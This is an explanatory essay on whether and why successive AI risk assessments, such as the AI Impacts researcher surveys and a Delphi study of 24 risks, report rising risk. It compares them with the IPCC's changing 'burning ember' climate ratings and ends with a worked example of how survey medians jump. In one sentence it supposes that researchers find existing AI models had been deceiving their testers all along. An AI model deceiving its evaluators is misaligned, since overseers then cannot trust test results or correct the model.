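# Do successive AI risk assessments report rising risk, and why?

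## What an assessed risk level is and what can move it

Several groups repeatedly assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Survey teams ask AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is. Forecasting organisations ask panels of experts what will happen by given dates, an international group of scientists writes a recurring report on AI safety, and the companies that build the most capable systems publish their own risk reports. An edition is one round of any of these assessments. Readers compare each new edition's figures with those of previous editions to see whether the danger has grown.

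AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs one such series. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. One question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5% in the 2023 edition. It rose to 10% in the next edition, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results.

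AI Impacts collected the two sets of answers in October 2023 and December 2024, so the median doubled in fourteen months. Several explanations are compatible with that increase. AI may have become twice as dangerous in that time, researchers may have learned more about a danger that already existed in 2023, a different mix of researchers may have replied, or researchers may have grown more worried without learning anything new.

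An assessed risk level is the probability, grade or wording that an assessment attaches to a stated harm. It is distinct from the risk itself, which nobody can measure directly. An upward revision is a higher assessed level for the same stated harm in a later edition. It directly reflects a change in what people believe or in how someone measured their beliefs, so readers can draw conclusions about the danger only once they know why the level rose.

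### The parts of a risk statement

Risk managers define risk in different ways. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, defines it as the possibility that an undesired event will occur. The paper notes that risk is also commonly defined as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, or as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The last definition is the most useful for comparing editions of an assessment, because a probability means little unless the reader knows which harm it refers to.

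To interpret an assessed risk level, a reader needs to know seven things: the harm, the time span, any condition attached, whether the assessors counted safeguards, the scale, who answered, and how their answers were combined. Two recent assessments, the AI Impacts survey and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), differ on nearly all of these. The second put 24 AI risks to 272 experts in a Delphi study, where experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. A Delphi study is a form of elicitation, which is any structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ratings from experts.

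| Part | AI Impacts, 2024 edition | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Catastrophe from a given risk, e.g. over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost |
| Time span | None stated | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Condition | None stated | One of two policy scenarios |
| Safeguards | Left to the respondent | Rated without and with added mitigations |
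| Scale | Percentage | Probabilities spread over five defined levels of severity |
| Who answered | Researchers who had published at six leading AI venues | Invited experts on AI |
| Combination | Median (the mean also appears) | Mean |

An assessed risk level depends on how harm is defined. Under the Delphi scale, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, and so does a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify. They also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That figure is not directly comparable to the 10% from AI Impacts, which covers extinction or disempowerment, has no deadline,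 and comes from a different group of people.

An assessed risk level can also change with the conditions attached to the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel to answer questions both with no condition and assuming rapid AI progress. With no condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's largest economies to stay about the same. Assuming rapid progress, the experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. If one edition reported the unconditional answer and the next reported the conditional one, risk would appear to rise only because of the added assumption.

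An assessed risk level also depends on which safeguards it takes into account. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts to estimate something close to both. Their business-as-usual scenario is not fully "inherent", because organisations and governments keep their existing practices and only add no further AI-specific mitigations. In that scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts and the harms were the same in both scenarios, so the reported risk level depends heavily on which scenario a reader quotes.

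Inherent and residual risk can also move separately. Suppose a system has an inherent risk of 10% and its safeguards stop 80% of the harm, leaving a residual risk of 2%. Its successor has an inherent risk of 20%, but better safeguards stop 90% of the harm, so the residual risk is still 2%. An edition that gives only the residual figure will show no change, although safety now depends far more on the safeguards working. If the second edition switches from residual to inherent risk without making this clear, readers will see a jump from 2% to 20%.

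Many surveys don't mention safeguards in the question, so respondents have to guess what governments and companies will do, and their estimates include that guess without showing it. A reader's comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* says that some of the optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. A forecaster who assumed this would raise their estimate on hearing that a planned law had failed, even if their view of the technology hadn't changed.

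The scale used to grade a risk can hide some changes and exaggerate others. For rare harms without historical data, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities. That seems sensible, since the data can't support more precision. But if a band runs from 1% to 10%, a rise from 2% to 8% doesn't change the grade, while a rise from 9% to 11% moves it up a band. Verbal grades have the same problem, and an author can also redefine them between editions. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the thresholds in their severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

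The group of people who answer a survey can change even when the rule for inviting them stays the same. AI Impacts draws its sample from people who publish at leading research venues. According to Portfolio, its researchers think the sample probably underrepresents people at the frontier AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at those venues.

The way a survey combines answers deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because people answer in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. If 51 of 101 researchers say 5% and 50 say 10%, the median is 5%. If one person then moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises only from 7.48% to 7.52%. A milder version of this appears in real surveys. The median on the AI Impacts question doubled while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Neither statistic shows how far apart the respondents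 were. Hanania gives the quartiles from December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

### Forecasts of an event, forecasts over a span, and ratings of current systems

The time span of an assessment determines what a rise in assessed risk can mean. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of forecast. In fixed-event forecasts, the target stays the same while the date of forecasting changes. For example, in April 2022 the German government predicted economic growth of 2.2% for that year, and in July the European Commission predicted 1.4%. In fixed-horizon forecasts, the time between forecast and target stays the same, as when a meteorologist predicts every day what the temperature will be twelve hours later.

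A fixed-event forecast of AI risk gives the probability of a harm by a date that stays the same across editions, such as extinction by 2100, so each new edition covers a shorter period. A fixed-horizon forecast gives the probability within a set span from the date of asking, such as the next 100 years, so the period stays the same length but starts and ends later in each edition. The main AI Impacts question has no date. It behaves roughly like a fixed-event forecast without a deadline, though each respondent may have had their own deadline in mind.

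Developers' risk reports mostly rate the danger posed by the AI systems that exist when the edition is written. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe one form of this rating, the risk tier, which is a category based on expected harm. An assessor places a system in a tier at set points from before its training until after its release. Each tier requires its own precautions, and some precautions can move a system into a lower tier. They note that in practice most developers have measured capability, meaning what a system can do in tests, and treated it as a guide to risk.

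A rating of current systems can rise because the systems became more dangerous. A forecast differs because it already allows for future systems. Someone who estimated in 2022 the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had to consider every system that would be built by then. If the systems of 2026 are exactly as powerful as this person expected, their arrival gives no reason to raise the estimate, even though a rating of current systems would have gone up every year. As long as the method stays the same, a forecast of one future event changes only when the assessors learn something or change their judgment. They may well learn about people's choices, such as a government dropping a safety law or a company releasing a model it had promised to hold back.

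A rising rating and a flat forecast can both be correct if AI is getting more dangerous at about the expected pace.

### Four causes of a rise

Hazard change is a change in the systems, their use or their safeguards that alters the danger itself. A new, more capable model is the clearest example, but the danger can also change while the model stays the same. Caputo and colleagues point out that the threat from a system also depends on its users' abilities and its environment. For example, a model becomes more dangerous when criminals learn to use it well, or less dangerous when its likely targets repair their defences.

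Evidence accumulation means learning more about a danger that has not itself changed. Capability tests regularly add such evidence. Caputo and colleagues describe them as lower bounds on what a model can do, since a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right approach. When testers find a better one, the risk rating of a year-old model can suddenly rise. Climate science has a clearer example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has raised its risk ratings for the same amounts of warming, so a hotter planet cannot explain the increases.

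Hazard change and evidence accumulation are harder to tell apart in a forecast, because forecasters learn of both through new information. The cause depends on what that information is about. If forecasters raise their estimate because a government abandoned a rule they had counted on, the cause is hazard change, because the danger itself changed relative to what they had allowed for. If they raise it because researchers found that existing models had been able to deceive their testers all along, the cause is evidence accumulation, because the danger was already there.

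A method change is a change in the question, the scale, the panel or the way of combining answers, and it can have very large effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from the dates that researchers expect for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When researchers were asked instead about the similar-sounding "full automation of labour", the median date differed by more than 69 years. Wording also affects answers about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, a variant that mentioned human inability to control future AI had a median of 10%, against 5% for the general wording, a gap as large as the whole rise between the two editions.

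An anchor question is one that assessors repeat word for word in every edition so that readers can compare the answers. AI Impacts uses this method to keep changes in wording from affecting its results. Almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Repeating questions doesn't protect against changes in who replies.

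The remaining cause is changed judgement without new evidence, where the same people answer the same question with the same information but give a different number. They may have thought about it for longer, been influenced by their colleagues' mood, or read a month of alarming headlines that told them nothing new. This is the hardest cause to observe. It also overlaps with evidence accumulation, since a colleague's argument may include a new fact, and a Delphi study deliberately exposes experts to each other's arguments. In practice, an analyst usually infers changed judgement by ruling out the other causes, which is only weak support for it.

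A single rise can have several of these causes, and they can also offset each other. For example, developers may add safeguards that reduce the danger in the same year that better tests show it to be greater than assessors had thought. The rating could then stay the same even though both the danger and the evidence about it had changed.

### What the calendar does to a forecast

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.2% in every year, for ever, and that everyone knows this. The figure is only an illustration. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

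1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

The formula gives a risk of 14.5% for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and 13.8% for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. The danger per year is the same, so the fixed-event forecast has fallen by 0.7 percentage points only because four years passed without a catastrophe. The risk over the next 100 years, by contrast, is 18.1% from both starting points.

The yearly hazard can therefore rise slightly while a fixed-event series stays flat. If forecasters gave a 14.5% risk by 2100 in 2022 and give the same figure in 2026, the same total now covers 74 years instead of 78, which implies a yearly hazard of about 0.21%, some 5% higher than before. The effect is modest for a 2100 deadline but serious for a close one. For a question about 2030, half of the time that was left in 2022 would have passed by 2026.

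Few people who worry about advanced AI think that the danger is the same every year, however. Many expect it to begin in earnest when much more capable systems arrive. Suppose instead that the hazard is zero until the start of 2045 and 0.5% a year from then on. The fixed-event forecast now holds still and the fixed-horizon forecast moves:

| Assumed hazard | Forecast | Asked in 2022 | Asked in 2026 |
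|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% every year | By 2100 | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.2% every year | Next 100 years | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| None until 2045, then 0.5% a year | By 2100 | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| None until 2045, then 0.5% a year | Next 30 years | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The 30-year figure rises by more than half only because the window now reaches four years further into the dangerous period. Nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Anyone who converts a forecast for 2100 into one for the next 100 years therefore has to assume how the danger changes over time, and should state that assumption.

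### What an earlier arrival date does to a forecast

Expected dates for advanced AI have moved a good deal, and they can raise a risk forecast by themselves. Suppose that catastrophe can happen only if HLMI arrives. Then

risk by 2100 = chance of HLMI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe given HLMI

Suppose a panel puts the chance of catastrophe given HLMI at 10% in both editions of an assessment. In the first edition, it gives HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, so the overall risk is 7%. In the second, it raises that chance to 90%, so the overall risk is 9%. The assessed risk has risen by more than a quarter, although the panel thinks HLMI is no more dangerous than before. If the overall risk had instead stayed at 7% while the chance of HLMI rose to 90%, the chance of catastrophe given HLMI would have fallen to about 7.8%. The overall figure can therefore stay the same even when the panel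 comes to think HLMI is more likely and less dangerous.

This calculation is simplified because it treats the 10% as independent of when HLMI arrives. HLMI that arrives in 2040 has sixty years to cause a catastrophe before the deadline, while HLMI that arrives in 2095 has only five. An early arrival may also be more dangerous in itself, because it leaves governments and developers less time to prepare. Either effect would make the overall risk rise by more than the calculated amount.

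The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so HLMI in 2047 counts just as much as HLMI in 2042. The move in the median date for HLMI from 2047 to 2042 therefore doesn't by itself explain the rise from 5% to 10% between the same two editions. The earlier date could have raised the answer only if respondents also came to think HLMI more likely to arrive at all, or more dangerous for arriving sooner, or if they had a deadline of their own in mind. To separate these possibilities, a survey would have to ask the same respondents for the chance of HLMI and for the chance of catastrophe given HLMI.

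### A checklist for comparing two editions

1. Write out the harm in each edition, with its thresholds. If one edition counts disempowerment or financial loss and the other counts only deaths, the difference between their figures is not an upward revision.
2. Label each figure as a fixed-event forecast, a fixed-horizon forecast, a forecast with no date or a rating of current systems. Compare only figures with the same label, or convert one and state the path of danger over time that the conversion assumes.
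3. Find the condition. Where an overall risk depends on HLMI or on rapid progress, separate the chance of the condition from the risk given the condition.
4. Match inherent risk with inherent risk and residual risk with residual risk. If the question did not mention safeguards, note that respondents supplied their own guess.
5. Check whether the definitions of the grades or bands changed. If they did, place the older result on the newer scale before comparing.
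6. Compare the people who answered as well as the rule for inviting them. If some people answered both times, look at their answers separately.
7. Calculate the same statistic for both editions, and look at the mean and the quartiles beside the median.
8. Date each edition by when people answered. The AI Impacts answers from December 2024 were more than eighteen months old when the results came out.
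9. Look for an anchor question, and trust it above any figure that needed converting.

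## How climate assessments raised their risk ratings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research and publishes assessment reports. Since 2001 it has repeatedly rated the same five groups of climate risks, and the ratings have usually risen each time. Each rating applies to a stated amount of global warming, while most AI risk assessments have no comparable reference point. This makes the causes of a rise in the IPCC's ratings easier to trace, though some remain hard to separate.

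### How to read a burning ember

In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Science alone can't establish where danger begins, since that depends partly on which losses people care about. The authors of one chapter in the IPCC's Third Assessment Report (2001) instead described how risk grows with temperature for five "Reasons for Concern":

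- Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and small island states
- Extreme weather events, such as heat waves and floods
- The distribution of impacts, meaning how unevenly harm falls on different regions and people
- Global aggregate impacts, such as total economic damage or the number of lives affected
- Large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

The IPCC draws each of these as a bar beside a temperature scale. The colour at a given temperature shows the assessed risk level: white for undetectable, yellow for moderate, red for high and, since 2014, purple for very high. The colours blend where the authors are unsure where one level ends and the next begins. The bars are nicknamed "burning embers" because they look like glowing coals. The 2001 authors avoided green because readers might have taken it to mean safe.

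On this diagram, the colors move down to lower temperatures when the risk rating goes up. If a bar turns red at 3°C in one edition and at 2°C in the next, the authors now consider 2°C of warming more dangerous than they did before.

The colours in the diagrams come from expert judgement about published research. According to the review *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), the 2001 assessment's authors chose them in meetings, without a systematic procedure or record. Some of the review's authors helped to make the diagrams.

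### Two embers from 2001 to 2022

The ember for large-scale singular events shows the most striking change. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) did not include an updated diagram of the five Reasons for Concern, so Smith, Schneider and colleagues published one separately in *Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009). They measured warming from 1990, so the table adds 0.6°C to their figures to match the later editions, which measure it from the late nineteenth century. The 2001 figure for high risk comes from Zommers and colleagues, and the last three rows come from *Reasons for concern*, an article by the Met Office, the UK's national weather service.

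| Edition | Warming at which risk becomes moderate (°C) | High (°C) | Very high (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Assessment, 2001 | Higher than in 2009 | About 5.5 | No such grade |
| Smith and colleagues, 2009 | Starts near 1.6 | Starts near 3.1 | No such grade |
| Fifth Assessment, 2014 | 0.6–1.6 | 1.6–3.6 | Not assessed |
| 1.5°C special report, 2018 | Ends at 1.0 | Ends at 2.5 | Above 5 |
| Sixth Assessment, 2022 | 0.7–1.0 | 1.5–2.5 | 2.5–4.0 |

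The temperature at which risk is rated high fell by more than half over two decades, but it didn't fall in every assessment. Zommers and colleagues put the 2018 figure below 2°C, and the middle of the 2022 range is 2.0°C, so it stayed roughly the same between those two assessments. Over the same four years, the temperature for very high risk fell from above 5°C to between 2.5°C and 4°C. The IPCC has low confidence in that range because it is unsure how far the sea would rise at higher levels of warming.

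The risk rating for extreme weather moved in both directions. In 2001, risk became high between 1.6°C and 2.6°C of warming. In 2009, Smith and colleagues moved the start of high risk to just below 1.6°C. The 2014 assessment lowered the rating slightly, placing the risk levels at somewhat higher temperatures. By 2022 the rating had risen again, and high risk began between 1.0°C and 1.5°C.

Between 2001 and the 2009 update, the average midpoint of the step from moderate to high risk across the five embers fell from 2.85°C to 1.5°C, according to a comparison that Zommers and colleagues cite. Some steps, including those for threatened systems and for the distribution of impacts, hardly moved for several editions. The Sixth Assessment set lower temperatures for high or very high risk than the Fifth did in all five embers.

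### New evidence as the explanation

In the abstract of their review, Zommers and colleagues conclude that later editions have mostly assigned more risk to the same amount of warming, "reflecting accumulating scientific evidence". They are more cautious in the main text, where they write that scientific advances and a broader literature appear to explain most of the differences, but that a full account of the causes would need further analysis.

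Ice sheets are the best-documented case. Smith and colleagues had medium confidence that warming of 1–4°C above 1990 would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia. They started the red section at 2.5°C, the midpoint of that range. By 2014, researchers had new evidence that ice sheets shrank during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. By 2018, observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already in the early stages of an instability. Each finding was a specific reason to start the red section at a lower temperature.

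For extreme weather, some of the new evidence concerned people's ability to cope. A heat wave killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003, and Hurricane Katrina devastated part of the United States in 2005. Smith and colleagues took both as signs that societies adapt less well than experts had assumed. Katrina counted as evidence whether or not climate change caused it, because it showed how vulnerable a rich country was to any storm of that size.

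Some of the evidence became available only because the planet warmed. Researchers watched coral reefs die at 1°C of warming and used those observations when rating the risk at 2°C. The two causes are linked even in this favourable case, because a growing hazard produces evidence about larger hazards to come.

Better detection can also lower the temperature at which risk moves from undetectable to moderate, even if the damage at each temperature is the same. Since 2014, risk has counted as moderate once scientists can detect its impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. The thresholds for high and very high risk depend on how severe and widespread the harm is, so changes in them are better evidence about danger.

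### What else changed between editions

The IPCC's methods changed over the same years, and so did the people making the judgements. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in the Fourth Assessment had worked on its 2001 predecessor. The later authors also wrote down criteria for choosing which risks mattered, such as size, timing and reversibility.

In 2014 the IPCC added the "very high" grade and began attaching confidence levels to the steps. The new grade can make risk appear to have risen, because a temperature that was red in 2001 could turn purple, the new grade's color, in 2014 even if no one thought it more dangerous. A fair comparison therefore uses only the steps that exist in both editions. Confidence levels can also affect where a step appears to start, because experts can usually be more confident in a wider temperature range, and a wider range may begin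 at a lower temperature.

For a 2019 special report on land, eight authors then used formal elicitation, working from a database of more than 300 papers. Each privately estimated the temperatures at which risk would step from one level to the next and gave reasons. They could revise their estimates in a second, Delphi-style round, and then they discussed each step until they agreed. On the stability of food supplies, their estimates for two steps grew closer between the first two rounds, while their estimates for the step to high risk hardly changed. Another 2019 report, on the oceans, used a scoring system with nine measures of risk and no formal elicitation. The Sixth Assessment's ratings of the Reasons for Concern drew on structured elicitation with input from more than 110 authors.

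The component risks behind each rating changed too. In 2014 the IPCC identified 102 "key risks" (risks that could become severe) and used them to check the embers. O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues reported more than 120 in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, the corresponding chapter of the Sixth Assessment.

A comparison within the Sixth Assessment cycle gives some idea of how much the selection of risks can affect average ratings. In *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) compiled a database of every ember since 2001 and compared embers for particular regions with embers for global systems, leaving out the five Reasons for Concern. At around 3°C of warming, the average regional rating was about half a level higher. Marbaix and colleagues suggest that a risk affecting several regions counts several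 times in the regional group but only once in the global group. The global group also includes parts of the ocean, such as the abyssal plains, that few scientists expect to suffer severe harm. Most other chapters rated only risks already selected for their severity. If one edition covered mainly ocean systems and the next covered mainly severe regional risks, the average rating would rise because of the selection.

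At least one method change tended to lower ratings. The 2014 requirement to attribute impacts to climate change made moderate risk harder to establish at low levels of warming. Zommers and colleagues think this probably contributed to the lower rating for extreme weather that year. They also note that temperatures became more precise after the 2001 edition, which used broad ranges such as "2°C–3°C", and they therefore advise against reading much into small differences from that edition.

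### How far the record separates evidence from method

Neither errors in reading the IPCC's diagrams nor a revised estimate of past warming can explain the changes in the database. Before 2018 the IPCC didn't publish the numbers behind its embers, so researchers had to read them off the diagrams, with an error of about 0.1°C. Climate scientists also revised their estimate of how much the planet had already warmed. According to Marbaix and colleagues, that revision would move impacts in the Fifth Assessment up the scale by only 0.08°C, but several of the steps moved by roughly 1°C between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments.

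The IPCC attributes those larger changes to new evidence and knowledge, but its experts didn't always systematically record why they had placed each step where they did. Marbaix and colleagues note that in some cases the reasons may be unavailable to anyone without records of the original discussions. This makes it difficult to tell whether a new panel read the same papers more pessimistically or a new procedure changed how the experts reached agreement.

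The case that new evidence was the main cause of the higher ratings is still fairly strong. Specific discoveries preceded some of the largest changes, and the best-understood change in method tended to lower ratings. But much of the testimony comes from people who worked on the assessments, and nobody can calculate from the published record how much of a given rise came from new evidence. To measure the effect of method, one panel would have to rate the 2014 literature under the 2022 rules. Zommers and colleagues call it critical to ensure that new science drives the changes, rather than differences in method or author bias.

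### Why the temperature axis matters

A rating at 2°C refers to a world that is 2°C warmer. If the planet warms from 0.9°C to 1.1°C between assessments, that alone can't raise the rating at 2°C. The warming brings the world closer to the red part of the bar without moving the colours.

For large-scale singular events, the midpoint of the transition to high risk fell from 2.6°C in the Fifth Assessment to 2.0°C in the Sixth. The planet warmed by about 0.19°C in the meantime, so the gap between the actual climate and high risk shrank by about 0.8°C. Roughly three quarters of that came from changed ratings and a quarter from warming, though the ranges are wide, so these shares are only approximate.

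Danger at a given temperature also depends on factors the axis doesn't fix. The IPCC distinguishes the climate hazard, such as a flood, from exposure (who and what is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). The risk at 2°C could rise between editions because more people had moved to low-lying coasts. The speed of warming also matters, because slower change gives people and ecosystems more time to adapt. The IPCC (2025) says its comparison of the Fifth and Sixth Assessments assumes low to no adaptation in both, which limits one of these differences.

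### What could serve as a fixed axis for AI

The AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment has no equivalent of temperature. An answer combines how capable AI will become with how dangerous it would be at each level of capability, so a rise in estimated risk could come from a change in either.

One substitute is a named model, which assessors could rate every year. The release of a more capable successor then couldn't raise the rating. But the danger from an unchanged model can change with its users and surroundings, and its developer might withdraw it. Most importantly, a rating of an existing model reveals little about systems that nobody has built, while a burning ember covers temperatures that the world hasn't yet reached.

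Rating risk at stated capability levels would be closer to the climate case. For example, assessors could describe an AI system that can do a month of a software engineer's work without help, and ask experts how dangerous the world would be if such systems were widely used. Asking the same questions about four or five such levels in each edition would produce something like an ember each time. High-level machine intelligence could be one of those levels, and asking how likely catastrophe would be if it arrived would give one point on the axis.

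This approach would work less well for AI than for climate, because AI capability has no agreed unit and a system can be excellent at programming but mediocre at biology. Even temperature, which has an agreed unit, causes problems. The 2019 ocean report multiplied sea-surface warming by 1.44 to estimate global warming, whereas twentieth-century observations suggest a factor of about 1.25. Sea-surface warming of 2°C therefore corresponds to 2.9°C of global warming under the first factor and 2.5°C under the second.

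Two AI systems with the same test scores can also behave very differently, depending on how their developers trained them and what safeguards are in place. A stated capability level would have to include assumptions about training and safeguards, much as the embers include an assumption about adaptation. There is also much less evidence from the past for AI. Geologists can study ice sheets in earlier warm periods to learn about 2°C of warming, but no earlier period had more capable AI.

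### Estimates that stayed level or moved both ways

New evidence can narrow an estimate without raising it, as happened with climate sensitivity, the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in its first three assessments, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, and narrowed the whole range to 2.5–4°C in 2021. After four decades of research, the central estimate was still close to the original one of about 3°C.

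Projections of sea-level rise moved much more. The top of the IPCC's main range for the end of this century fell from 110 cm in 1990 to 88 cm in 2001 and 59 cm in 2007, then rose to 98 cm in 2013 and 110 cm in the 2019 ocean report. The 2007 figure was low partly because it left out possible acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, which models couldn't yet represent well. In 2009, Smith and colleagues warned that the ice sheets might add more to sea levels than those models projected. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the editions used different emissions scenarios.

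One finding from the embers stayed the same. Marbaix and colleagues found that, at around 1.5–2°C of warming, another 1°C raises the average risk by about one level. Analysts had reached the same conclusion from the Fifth Assessment nearly ten years earlier.

### Whether climate scientists tend to understate

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, professional norms such as restraint and scepticism make scientists more afraid of exaggerating a danger than of understating it. If so, the ember ratings may have risen partly because the early ones were too low and later assessments corrected them.

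*A simple climate change model for the concerned public* gives further reasons to expect the IPCC to underestimate risk. Large groups of authors may leave out high-end estimates to avoid public disagreement, a scientist's reputation suffers less from an underestimate than from an overestimate, and governments lobby over the results. When Smith and colleagues published their new version of the burning embers diagram, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where two of them worked, announced the paper under the title *Risks of global warming have been underestimated*.

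The revised risk ratings don't establish that the earlier authors were biased, because an estimate can be reasonable given the evidence available and still turn out too low. No one can check the rating at 3°C against an observed outcome either, because the world hasn't warmed that much and instruments can't measure "high risk".

Comparing past projections with what happened is a better test, and the results are mixed. The low sea-level range projected in 2007 fits Brysse and colleagues' argument, but temperature projections don't fit it well. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared climate models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and found that most were about right after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Incentives can also favour exaggeration, since alarming results attract attention from journals and the press.

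Understating risk would matter most at very high levels of warming, where it is also hardest to detect. Marbaix and colleagues found that about 15% of the steps between risk levels in the Sixth Assessment cycle were rated with low confidence, and most of those were steps to very high risk. They suggest that researchers may have neglected high levels of warming because the 2015 Paris Agreement focused attention on 1.5°C and 2°C.

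## Reading repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys that ask AI researchers about catastrophe, with four editions from 2016 to December 2024. The median answer to each repeated question about catastrophe stayed the same until the last edition, when the median for the general question doubled. The questions change little between editions, so changes in wording can't explain much of any rise.

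### Who answered

For its surveys, AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who recently published at certain venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys in detail. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents to each survey.

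| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Invitations | – | About 4,300 (implied by the response rate) | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | Somewhat above 15% | About 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Answers on extinction or disempowerment | Not asked | – | About 2,640 | 1,489 |

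The 2024 edition drew 2,052 replies, but the analysis excluded 472, nearly a quarter, from people who had received invitations by mistake. The exclusion was reasonable, but because so many replies came from outside the intended group, the 10% response rate isn't strictly comparable with the previous year's 15%.

### Two kinds of catastrophe question

Since 2016 the survey has asked how likely HLMI is to lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. Since 2022 it has also asked what probability researchers put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is the general wording. A variant replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and another, which appeared by 2023, adds "within the next 100 years". Each respondent gets one of the three wordings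 at random.

The table gives the medians from AI Impacts and, for 2024, from Portfolio. A dash marks a result that the press coverage of the 2024 edition doesn't report.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general wording | Not asked | 5% | 5% (mean 16.2%) | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| The same, from inability to control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% | – |
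| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | – |
| All three wordings together | Not asked | – | 5% | 10% (mean 18.2%) |

The combined median for 2024 comes from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report.

The question about HLMI has been asked over the longest period. Respondents are roughly estimating the risk if HLMI is built, so changes in when they expect it to arrive should affect their answers less than they would affect an overall forecast. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. During that period, ChatGPT launched and two open letters about AI safety were widely publicised.

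In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question, according to Grace and colleagues. The 51% must belong to the wording about control, because the other questions all had a median of 5%, which means that at most half of their respondents said 10% or more. In 2024, the share was 51% across the three extinction wordings combined, and 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance.

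The answers to the wording about control are hard to reconcile with the others. Extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet its median estimate was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Naming a specific cause seems to make people picture the danger more vividly and give a higher number.

### How a median can double while the mean barely moves

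For the question with the general wording, the median answer doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by 2.1 percentage points. The median can jump like this because most people answer in round numbers.

The invented figures below show how small a change is enough. They describe 100 respondents in each of two editions and roughly resemble the real results. The only difference is that six people answer 10% instead of 5% in the second edition.

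| Answer | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 people | 30 people |
| 5% | 25 | 19 |
| 10% | 19 | 25 |
| 25% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 70% | 9 | 9 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
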